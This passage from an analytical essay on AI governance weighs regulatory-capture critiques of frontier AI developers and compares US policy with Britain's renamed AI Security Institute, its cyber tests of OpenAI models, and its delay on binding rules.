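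*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler kind of influence. The legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished between avoiding an existing law and changing future law, and Yew and Judge classify AI evaluations as a way of changing future law. A company that develops tests for dangerous capabilities becomes the authority on them, and can offer voluntary testing as an alternative to regulation. It can also say that the science is too immature for strict rules. Amodei made that argument during the debate over SB 1047, and OpenAI had told the government in 2023 to concentrate on improving evaluations.

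Yew and Judge's account explains why developers could support AISI and oppose SB 1047 in the same month, since AISI produced evidence but could not act on it. But they do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. The science really was immature, and a government that knew little about frontier models had to learn about them from outsiders.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) extend the criticism to safety researchers. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk people already accept in ordinary life.

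Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set such a threshold for AI, so companies and safety organisations have set their own. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning the use of established engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in much weaker senses. They also think that talk of an arms race and existential risk has helped to justify the rapid military use of unreliable systems.

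The Seoul commitments are a good example of their point, because each company chose its own threshold for intolerable risk. But their evidence is historical and conceptual, and does not measure how much influence anyone had. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also fits their argument badly, because the developer itself called its model too unreliable.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) responds to the theory of capture by arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulations that would keep out competitors. It presents a greater risk, that professions such as law and medicine would use an AI regulator to protect themselves. The fight over SB 1047 supports the first claim. But a company can also capture policy by keeping it weak, and most of the critics who blame capture think this is what happened.

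The end of Biden's binding reporting duty is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that little broke. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026 is also hard to explain if developers controlled policy throughout. The critics are more convincing about why the arrangement was so easy to dismantle. It consisted mostly of promises, so a new president had little to repeal.

### The same developers in Britain

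Britain is a useful comparison because its government dealt with many of the same developers, faced the same Chinese competition and had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. But in July 2024 British voters elected Labour, which had promised new law on frontier AI.

Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's Paris speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* instead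 described a turn towards military uses of AI, citing a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

A centre-left government had no domestic reason to worry about what Republicans associated with the word "safety". It may have wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, or it may have thought the narrower name was clearer. Either way, the new name did not require the institute to be less open. It published a long *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that December and kept testing American models through 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened that to 4.7 months by February. The institute then found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded even the faster trend.

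On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published its tests of OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the network's security, and the testers had not planted a way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

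The public therefore learned about an American model's hacking ability from a British agency, while CAISSI was still publishing nothing as of November. OpenAI was willing to let one government publish alarming results, so CAISSI probably published nothing because American officials chose not to, rather than because developers refused to cooperate. This is the comparison's clearest result, and it supports the view that the American institute lost its independence mainly because the administration changed.

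The comparison leads to a different conclusion about binding rules, because Britain didn't pass any either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, noted that the Labour government had yet to deliver the frontier law it had promised. By October 2026 ministers still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). That month the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Yet *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that in December the government was putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated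 AI law, and hoped to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get that agreement.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December why the UK had rejected a law to slow frontier AI. He said it "would be counterproductive" if the country lost access to frontier models because of a British law (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He thought no single country could pass such a law on its own. A government can therefore delay binding rules even if it has no Republican president and isn't hostile to the idea of safety.

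But Britain's delay does less to explain the American one than it seems to. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks Washington's direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. A developer might withhold a model from Britain and lose a modest share of its sales, whereas an American company can hardly leave the United States. Reynolds's worry is therefore reasonable for Britain but would be a weak reason for Congress to delay.

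The British institute also had a far larger budget, which probably helped it publish more, although a small budget does not explain an order to stop. British ministers were watching Washington, so their decisions were not independent of Trump's. The institute could not block a release, so its good relations with developers do not show how they would treat a British regulator that could.

### How the two changes reinforced each other

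The election determined when the federal government reversed its policy, and the partisan meaning of "safety" largely determined which programmes survived. The government publicly justified the reversal by citing rivalry with China. The cost of binding rules mattered most to the developers and was already changing their behaviour in 2024. Differences between the companies' leaders explain some of what cost does not.

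The developers' change of position probably made Trump's policy reversal easier. Several of them had asked Congress to protect AISI, and it survived, although officials also had their own reasons to keep it. By contrast, neither OpenAI nor Google used its March 2025 submission to ask Trump to restore the reporting duty, and he lost almost no political support within the industry by ending it.

The new government then changed what developers could ask for. Complying with state laws had not become much more expensive in the seven months between OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 and its request for exemption from state rules, but the company now had an administration that might grant the request. If Harris had won, OpenAI would probably still have opposed bills like SB 1047, but it would have been negotiating with a government that could already require it to report.
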